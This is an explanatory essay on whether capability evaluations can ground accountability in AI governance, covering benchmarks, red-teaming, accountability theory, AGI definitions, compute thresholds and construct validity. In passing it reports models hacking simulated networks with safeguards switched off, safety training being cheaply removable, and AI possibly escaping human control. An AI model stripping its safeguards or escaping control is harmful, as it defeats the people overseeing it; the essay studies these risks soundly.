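# Capability Evaluation as a Basis for Accountability in AI Governance

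## What is a capability evaluation, and what does accountability require?

A capability evaluation is a structured test meant to support a claim about what an AI system can do, such as write working software or break into a computer network. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run such tests before a model is released. Since about 2023, companies and governments have also used the results to decide who must take which precautions. Companies promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability, and some laws require developers to test their models and report what they find. Whether tests can serve this purpose is partly a technical question, because a test may not measure what its designers think it measures, and partly a political one, because a score does not by itself require anyone to act.

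### Models and systems

A model is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output. People use it as part of a system, which combines the model with a harness of instructions, software and tools, and often with filters that block certain requests. A model given a command line and a day to work can do much that it cannot do in a chat window. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommended testing models both with and without such additions.

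Even "the model" is ambiguous, because one model may have many versions. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) defines models this way. It requires a company assessing risk to consider the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, as well as those in wide use. The European Commission describes the code as applying only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Versions can differ greatly. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, tested a newer checkpoint (a saved stage of development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which still had the same product name. In 3 of 10 attempts, it solved a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower that no model had solved before.

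### Capability, propensity and impact

A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does it, while a propensity is what it tends to do. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) describe this as the difference between how a model could behave in real use and how it would. A test of propensity can be a poor proxy for real-world risk, and Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but did not account for the removal of its safeguards, which further training can bypass cheaply.

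Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities they took over a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success gives way to failure, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half, and more capability never lowers it. Propensities work differently, because too little or too much caution can ruin a decision. The researchers therefore multiplied a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only within a certain range. Suppose a system prefers red and has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red produces the wrong choice,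 but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. But they induced the propensities artificially and studied mild ones, such as colour preference and risk aversion, which are quite different from a tendency to deceive. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method, which is still new, to 28 propensities. When an AI rater judged the battery's test items without seeing the intended answer range, it matched that range exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

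Impact is the effect on the world when people use a system. It depends on who the users are, what they could have done without the system and how well others can defend themselves, none of which are properties of the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) therefore separates three layers of testing: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for effects on people because models with comparable scores can lead to different outcomes for different users.

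In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in computing. This is strong evidence of capability, even allowing for a set-up error that, according to Thesis9, gave the model a head start. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs are weak evidence of how the public product responds to a would-be hacker. There was also no security team watching the network, so the test doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed against a company that was monitoring its systems.

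The *Code of Practice* lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, along with what it calls affordances, such as access to tools or the degree of human oversight. Capabilities and propensities overlap somewhat, since the Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, although reliability is part of what most people mean when they say a system can do something.

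### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark cannot establish how a system affects human behaviour or performance, because it involves no experiment on people.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a system to give dangerous help or behave in forbidden ways, changing their approach as they go. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises the usual practice because testers tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search.

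An agent task suite gives the model tools and a working environment and records whether it completes multi-step tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the AI Security Institute has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. It also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, one of which takes 32 steps. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a related but looser method, in which researchers set one or a few very long tasks, often with live services, and read the record of what the system did instead of averaging scores.

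An uplift study is a randomised experiment in which some participants get access to an AI system and others do not. The uplift is the difference in what the two groups achieve. An uplift study is the natural design for testing whether a model helps a novice do something dangerous. An agent task suite is a closer test of whether the model could do it alone.

### How testing came to carry governance

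Shevlane and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. They were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and wanted the results to inform decisions about training, deployment, security and reporting to outsiders. They also warned that people might trust the tests too much, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. The UK founded what is now the AI Security Institute the same year. In spring 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to assess whether their models had breached them, and the EU's AI Act made evaluation compulsory for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In *International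 AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks, their policies for managing such risks, during 2025. They found that most of these efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law.

### Accountability as a relation

A developer can do all of this testing and still answer to no one. The most useful account of what is missing comes from outside AI, in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens complained that accountability had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a definition narrow enough to check against real institutions. Under this definition, an actor (a person or an organisation) must explain its conduct to a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum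 can then question the actor about the quality of the information and the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of consequences, even if none are ever imposed, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who often have no formal power to punish, can still secure redress. Consequences can include fines and bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. When auditors expose waste, for example, parliament puts pressure on the minister.

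On this definition, transparency is not accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, has no forum unless some body has the task of reading it and asking questions. Accountability also concerns past conduct, whereas a test before release concerns what a model might do. The two are compatible because the accountable actor is the developer, not the model. The developer answers for its own decisions: how thoroughly it tested the model, what it concluded, and what it then released.

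Bovens was writing about public institutions, mainly those of the EU. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied the same conditions to several arrangements for governing AI and rated the US regime for AI medical devices as strong. Reviewers examine evidence before a device goes on sale, advisory committees debate it, and the regulator can order a recall or withdraw authorisation. Rost rated sentencing algorithms in US courts as strained, because trade secrecy blocks access to information about the tools and no structured forum makes the developer explain their errors. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the weakness in the sentencing case plainly lies in the institutions, since the tools are simple enough to audit.

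### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is about to release a model and wants to know whether the model can hack. Its staff build a simulated company network, give the model a command line and common attack tools, and run it 20 times with the safeguards off. The model reaches the target in 7 of them. With the safeguards on, it refuses every time. Larkfield releases the model with the safeguards on and sends the results to a national regulator, which is the forum.

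To be informed, the regulator needs more than "7 out of 20". It has to know which version Larkfield tested, whether that version is the one on sale, what the harness contained, how long each run could last, what counted as success, and whether Larkfield left out any runs. It also has to know how uncertain the result is, since seven successes in 20 are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%. And it has to allow for attackers who try more than once. An attacker who makes five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%.

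Questioning requires the means to doubt the answer. The regulator might ask whether the model would have done better with twice the time or a better harness. This is the problem of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. The *Code of Practice* calls for companies to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The regulator might also ask whether Larkfield tried seriously to get round its own safeguards or only made 20 polite requests. It can press these points only if Larkfield kept full records of the runs and somebody else can repeat them. It also needs Larkfield's reasons, because a score is not an argument for releasing a model.

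An evaluation result can have consequences only if someone has decided beforehand what it would trigger. Suppose a rule requires stronger protections for any model with a success rate of 20% or more (a simple capability threshold). Larkfield's model scored 35%, but the company's lawyers will point out that the range of plausible values starts at 18%, below the threshold. If high scores bring extra burdens, developers also have an incentive to test half-heartedly, so the regulator must be able to penalise poor testing as well as dangerous results.

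Accountability also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A security firm licenses the model, builds a better harness, and gets 15 successes out of 20. Larkfield, which trained the model, and the firm, which built the system, can each blame the other.

### Three demands on a result

Larkfield's result can support accountability only if it is valid, meaning that the 7 successes reflect an ability to hack and not some quirk of the simulated network. Shevlane and colleagues counted evading detection as part of offensive cyber ability, and a network that nobody is monitoring cannot test for that.

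The result also has to be acceptable to people who disagree about values. Someone chose to test for hacking and not for discrimination or job losses, and decided that one success in five was too many. A security firm that wants the model to find holes in its own network will judge that threshold differently from a hospital that cannot repair its machines quickly. Rost's test of legitimacy is whether those subject to a decision could reasonably accept the reasons for it, and that standard is hard for a pass mark to meet.

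The result must also be linked to a consequence. A body needs both the authority and the duty to act on the result, and Larkfield has to know this before it runs the test.

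## Why base rules on what AI systems can do?

Any rule for AI developers needs a trigger, the fact that brings its duties into force. The main argument for using capability as the trigger is that people can agree about what AI systems can do even when they agree about little else. One person may believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, has already arrived, while another thinks the phrase is meaningless. They may also disagree about whether to worry more about human extinction or about unfair hiring software. Both can still accept that two OpenAI models broke through the AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

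Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) turned this argument into a form of rule: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. His main example is the ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only in settings where determined users would reliably fail to get such help, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal it. The rule protects people who expect the ability to appear soon, while those who expect it never to appear should expect the rule to cost little more than the tests, so neither group has to persuade the other.

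### Agreement without shared reasons

Two ideas from political and legal theory explain how such agreements can work. John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" describes people with different and even inconsistent moral doctrines who converge on the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorised agreement" requires only that people settle on a particular rule or outcome, leaving the principles behind it open. Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They considered it suitable when a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks intractable, at least in the time available. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

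Stix and Maas hoped that researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, would cooperate with researchers concerned with far more powerful future systems. Both groups might support norms of caution about publishing research that others could misuse, some because they fear fraud and others because they fear the open development of advanced AI. Stix and Maas did not include capability thresholds among their examples, but the same reasoning applies. A hospital manager afraid of ransomware and a researcher afraid of losing control of AI could both want extra safeguards on any model that can break into a defended network. They can agree on this without sharing a principle about technology, so Sunstein's idea fits this case better than Rawls's.

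Stix and Maas also described three weaknesses of such agreements. They can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where they would break down. They are stopgaps, and settling early may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the drafting is careless, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stating a capability precisely helps with the vagueness but not the brittleness.

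### The trouble with defining AGI

A legislature could instead impose duties on anyone who builds AGI, but it would first have to define AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) describes six "traps" that the term creates for researchers, and at least two of them would also affect lawmakers. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about goals. Another is treating a political or ethical choice as purely technical. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Yet the paper notes that reporting in December 2024 suggested OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement defining it as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

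Better drafting would not remove the disagreement. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework leaves out physical tasks. Whether making coffee should count depends partly on a judgment about which human abilities matter.

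In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that researchers could solve the problem by improving the definition of AGI, and they credit *Levels of AGI* with avoiding some of the traps. They still recommend many specific goals instead of one grand one. Their advice is about research, but it suits regulators too, since it is much easier to check whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a network than whether it is generally intelligent.

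*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how far definitions of AGI diverge. It offers a framework for judging whether a definition could settle a public dispute. The framework rates each definition on five criteria, such as whether independent judges could apply it and whether it specifies which humans the machine has to match. Separately, it records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it and who may change it. Aguilera Briones then applies several definitions to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

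| What counts as the achievement | Example | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks better than people | A composite of common public arguments | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Replacing human labour | OpenAI's charter | Unclear without evidence of broad replacement |
| Reaching a level of both depth and breadth | *Levels of AGI* | No, the systems are only "Emerging AGI" |
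| Matching an adult's whole cognitive profile | A definition built on human psychometric tests | No, long-term memory is too weak |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | The ARC-AGI puzzles | No, the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% |
| Nothing, because no neutral definition exists | Critics of the term | The question has no yes-or-no answer |

These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so some verdicts may have changed. Aguilera Briones also chose and scored the definitions alone, and nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. But the reason the verdicts diverge does not depend on the scores. "Well-educated adult" can mean someone the machine must beat at a chosen set of tasks, or someone it must match in all ten areas of a psychological theory, so the same system can pass the first test and fail the second.

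### An objection to relying on evidence

Aguilera Briones concludes that evidence about capabilities cannot by itself settle the dispute over AGI. A test result is evidence for or against AGI only once somebody has decided what should count, such as economic output, breadth or speed of learning, and that decision is a value judgement about which kind of achievement matters. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. People who understand such a concept keep disagreeing about how to apply it, because using it means evaluating something as well as describing it.

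Someone therefore has to make the choice, and the people best placed to make it often have a stake in the answer. A declaration that AGI has arrived can move company valuations and trigger regulation, and it could once have changed Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI. According to Aguilera Briones, the terms in force from 2019 apparently left the first determination of AGI to OpenAI. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel to verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The episode shows how much can depend on who applies a definition, but it does not prove that the AGI clause was unworkable, because the companies did not say why they made these changes.

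The objection to AGI as a category also applies to the capability thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, because interested parties set those too. Aguilera Briones limits the argument about AGI to claims and rules that depend on that category, and accepts that research on dangerous capabilities can go ahead without it. But a regulator that gives up on defining AGI still has to rely on somebody's judgement about which abilities to test and how much ability is too much.

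Basing rules on capabilities lets the regulator keep those judgements separate from the finding. For example, a model from Larkfield, an invented developer, broke into a test network in 7 of 20 runs. Someone who thinks a threshold of 20% is absurdly strict can still accept the 7 successes. The label "AGI" doesn't allow this separation, because calling a system AGI already implies that it has done the things that matter. The common-ground argument therefore survives the objection, but it covers only the finding.

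### One intelligence or many

People can also accept a finding but disagree about what it means. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes in AI to two conceptions of intelligence. Realists see intelligence as a single, universal capacity measurable in any system, while pluralists see many context-bound capacities with no common scale. Researchers rarely state either view outright, and many hold a mixture.

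The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed the realist idea in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is how well a system π does in an environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight given to that environment. Adding up the weighted results over all environments gives Υ, the system's universal intelligence. The sum makes sense only if the environments are comparable, which pluralists deny. Desert ants find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask whether these ants are better navigators overall than forest animals.

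According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to support licensing, international standards, and rules based on general capabilities, whatever the application. Pluralists prefer rules that vary with the application and social context. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, but the Act also contains rules for general-purpose models, so one law can include both approaches.

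Realists and pluralists disagree less about narrow capabilities than this suggests. A pluralist can accept that a model broke into a particular network, and pluralists already favour separate tests for separate domains. They would doubt that the result is strong evidence about other networks, let alone other kinds of task. A realist might take it as a sign of growing general ability and want precautions for everything the model does. Both could support a rule about hacking, but only the realist has much reason to support a rule based on an overall intelligence score.

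Overall scores also depend on value judgements hidden in their weights. Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes rating AI systems from 0 to 10 on thirteen dimensions and combining the ratings, with weights from 4% to 11%. Deceptiveness has a weight of 8%, so a system with the highest possible rating for deceptiveness and zero for everything else would score 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 out of 10. Most people would want to know about such a system, but they could easily miss it if they saw only the total.

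### Four other triggers

The most established alternative is to base rules on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for doing so: compute correlates strongly with capability among models of a given type; it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify; and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that by tracking the resources needed for large training runs, regulators could see which companies were building bigger models and roughly predict how capable those models would be. According to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

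But compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the more computation it spends on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or add abilities through the harness without any retraining. Meanwhile, ordinary progress is pushing more models over the threshold. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

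Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. A company near the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as computers improved.

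Rules based on intended use avoid this problem because they apply to what people do with a system. They can cover a simple algorithm that discriminates against some job applicants, which no test for advanced capabilities would detect. They work less well for general-purpose models, whose uses are hard to foresee, and for dangers that arise during training, before there are any users. They also work less well against criminals, who will not declare what they intend to do.

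Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media. Regulators would have had to check huge numbers of ordinary businesses, many of which know little about how their AI systems work.

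Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate the developer as a whole, for example by covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI systems. This would address dangers that are not properties of any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a secret training method. Regulators would also not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Spending is easier to audit than capability. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. An article in Lawfare discusses a similar arrangement, in which a self-regulatory body under government supervision would set binding rules for all the leading developers. The main gap, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, is that smaller companies may eventually be able to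 build dangerous models too.

The last alternative is to base rules on harm. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used compute to decide which models it covered, but it would also have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. The state could have sued developers if a breach of that duty led to such harm. A rule of this kind does not require anyone to predict which capability will be dangerous, but it does require proof that the model caused the harm, which may be hard to get when an attacker has used several tools. Compensation also cannot help people who have already died, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed the company's assets.

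Capability is more closely tied to the danger than these alternatives, and a test can catch a dangerous small model that compute thresholds miss before anyone gets hurt. But capability is hard to check. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a weapon with and without a model's help. Since nobody can run that, testers use easier tasks, and he suggests acting when a model comes near the dangerous level rather than waiting until it gets there.

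Developers can also easily avoid capability triggers by not testing for the relevant capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties bring a company under regulation, it has an incentive not to investigate or disclose them. This is a serious problem for Maldonado's proposal that Congress replace compute thresholds with a regularly updated definition based on capabilities, because someone would have to test a model before knowing whether its developer was required to test it.

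The natural solution is to base the duty to test on spending or compute, and the required safeguards on the test results. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest something like this when they say covered developers might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities they find. The EU combines compute and capability differently, by letting a developer above the compute threshold show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the duty to test doesn't depend on a model's known capabilities, a company gains nothing by refusing to test, though it may still benefit from careless testing.

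### From findings to responses

People can agree on what should trigger a rule and still disagree about what should follow. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that industry and government mostly agree that the law should single out the most advanced AI systems, but they use terms that are not synonymous. Proposals for if-then rules also differ. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that reaches a dangerous capability can carry on once it has adequate safeguards. In Time, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory built on the same idea to propose a treaty under which countries, including the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Two people could therefore accept the same test results but disagree about whether the developer should improve its filters or stop.

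Testing alone cannot determine the level at which a rule should apply. Karnofsky's example is a model that gives a malicious user a "substantial chance" of making a "catastrophically damaging" weapon. Testers might estimate the chance at 5%, but whether that is substantial depends on how many people might try, what the safeguards would cost, and who would bear the cost and the danger. Karnofsky accepts that whether any such commitment is wise depends on these details.

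If-then rules also have a timing problem. They appeal partly because sceptics who don't expect the condition to be met can readily agree to them. Once a model meets the condition, those sceptics have to pay for the safeguards or accept a delay, which gives them a reason to reopen the question of whether the threshold was right. Stix and Maas warned about this brittleness. A developer can accept every test result and still abandon its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years.

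## What does it mean to say that a system can do something?

Larkfield's model broke into its test network in 7 of 20 runs. A rule needs a broader claim, such as "this model can break into company networks", which also covers untested networks and attackers with other tools. That claim has to be inferred from the count, so two people can accept the count and still disagree about the claim. They may have different ideas of what an ability is, or one of them may doubt that the network was realistic or think somebody else could have got better results from the model.

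### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long argued about what makes a person able to do something, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one of their answers to language models. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct answer would prove little, because he might have guessed, and a test in a dark room would be unfair, because he could fail it even if he had the skill. A natural proposal is that Kevin has the ability if he reliably answers correctly under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers have something like this in mind when they say a model can do a task.

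But reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or be sorting them by wear, which happens to give the right answers. Models do similar things. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as looking for shared words. It did worse when researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts failed. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning.

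Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt and settings, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model is "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it was doing that task rather than another, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. To test this, they propose checking that the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the user has told it to say 57 whatever the question, the answer won't change with the numbers, so getting it right is no evidence that the model can add.

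An evaluator who follows this account runs many cases under several sets of conditions, throws out the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how often the model succeeds in the rest. Reliable success under any one set of conditions is enough to show that the model can do the task. Comparing models by giving them all the same prompt may therefore be unfair, because a prompt that suits one can handicap another.

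The account also explains why refusals are weak evidence about ability. Larkfield's model refused every time with its safeguards on, so it made no attempts in those runs. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, not how well it does when it tries, which would make a refusal rate a measure of propensity.

In a well-known counterexample, safety training works so perfectly that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. Most people would say the model couldn't write it, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action the model is actually likely to take would lead to success. The problem matters little to a regulator as long as determined users can get round safety training. A more practical difficulty is that the test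 for trying needs changes that are clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. These are easy to find for addition but hard to find for translation, where almost any change of wording matters.

### The theory behind a score

Even a plain average depends on a view of what ability is. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Most published scores rely on classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century:

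φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is random error that averages to zero and doesn't depend on ability. On this theory every question is equally informative, so the evaluator only needs to count correct answers. Jo and Wilson describe four alternatives, including item response theory, the family of models from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used.

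| Theory | What a higher score means | What the evaluator needs besides the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | More correct answers on average | Nothing |
| Item response theory | More underlying ability, allowing for difficulty | Estimates of how hard each question is |
| Cognitive diagnostic models | Mastery of particular skills | A list of the skills each question requires |
| Bayesian skill networks | Mastery of skills that depend on one another | The same list, plus the links between skills |
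| Response-time models | Speed or effort as well as correctness | Records of the time or computation used |

All five came from the study of people, whose slips are roughly random. A model's errors are often systematic, because rewording a question or reordering the options can consistently raise or lower its performance. Jo and Wilson add a term for this, giving φ = θ + s(x) + ε, where s(x) is the effect of the wording x. If the same people write every question in the same style, the wording effects may not cancel out, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help.

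To show how much these choices matter, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as picking a rhyming word or spotting a sarcastic sentence. They used 20 rewordings of each question and analysed the results under four of the theories. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether words belonged to a category, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two skill-based methods gave different results for social reasoning. One could attribute some wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge, so its estimates of the models' social reasoning were much higher, although both methods analysed the same answers.

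The wording of the questions also affected scores. A model's accuracy on the original questions differed from its average over the rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points, and whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. In a test of causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model outscored a larger one on the original wording, and the same was true of two of Google's Gemma models, but the larger model in each pair did better on the rewordings.

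These models were tiny by 2026 standards. A quick check on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, which are stronger but now old, found gaps of up to about 8 points on one task and somewhat larger gaps on another. The effect may not be as large in current models. But the point about theories doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because any model's answers can be analysed in more than one way.

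Jo and Wilson don't claim that one theory is correct. They also discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which a simple average is good enough. They accept this use but want evaluators to state their assumptions, because others reuse the scores for different purposes, which could include setting a legal threshold. Drafters who applied a rule to any model scoring 80% on some benchmark would be adopting classical test theory, probably without noticing. A test of whether a model can break into a network leaves less room for such disputes, because the model either reaches the target or doesn't.

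### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. It was then treated as one kind of validity alongside content validity (whether the questions cover the subject) and criterion validity (whether scores match some outside standard, as when examiners check a medical licensing exam against doctors' later performance). Theorists now usually treat construct validity as the overall question and the other two as evidence about it. Tests of dangerous capabilities mostly lack an outside standard, because nobody can check a test of bioweapons skill against a set of real attacks.

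For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

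Some of the problems are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on a benchmark that takes its questions from that exam may not carry over to awkward numbers. The review covers academic papers, not the private tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities, which may be better or worse. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

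In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked benchmarks' results rather than their descriptions. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight for technical reasons, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. But "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as with other "reasoning" benchmarks. In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring method, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI model, predicted agreement better than the concept did.

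BBQ is a benchmark meant to measure social bias, but it seems to measure reasoning more than bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

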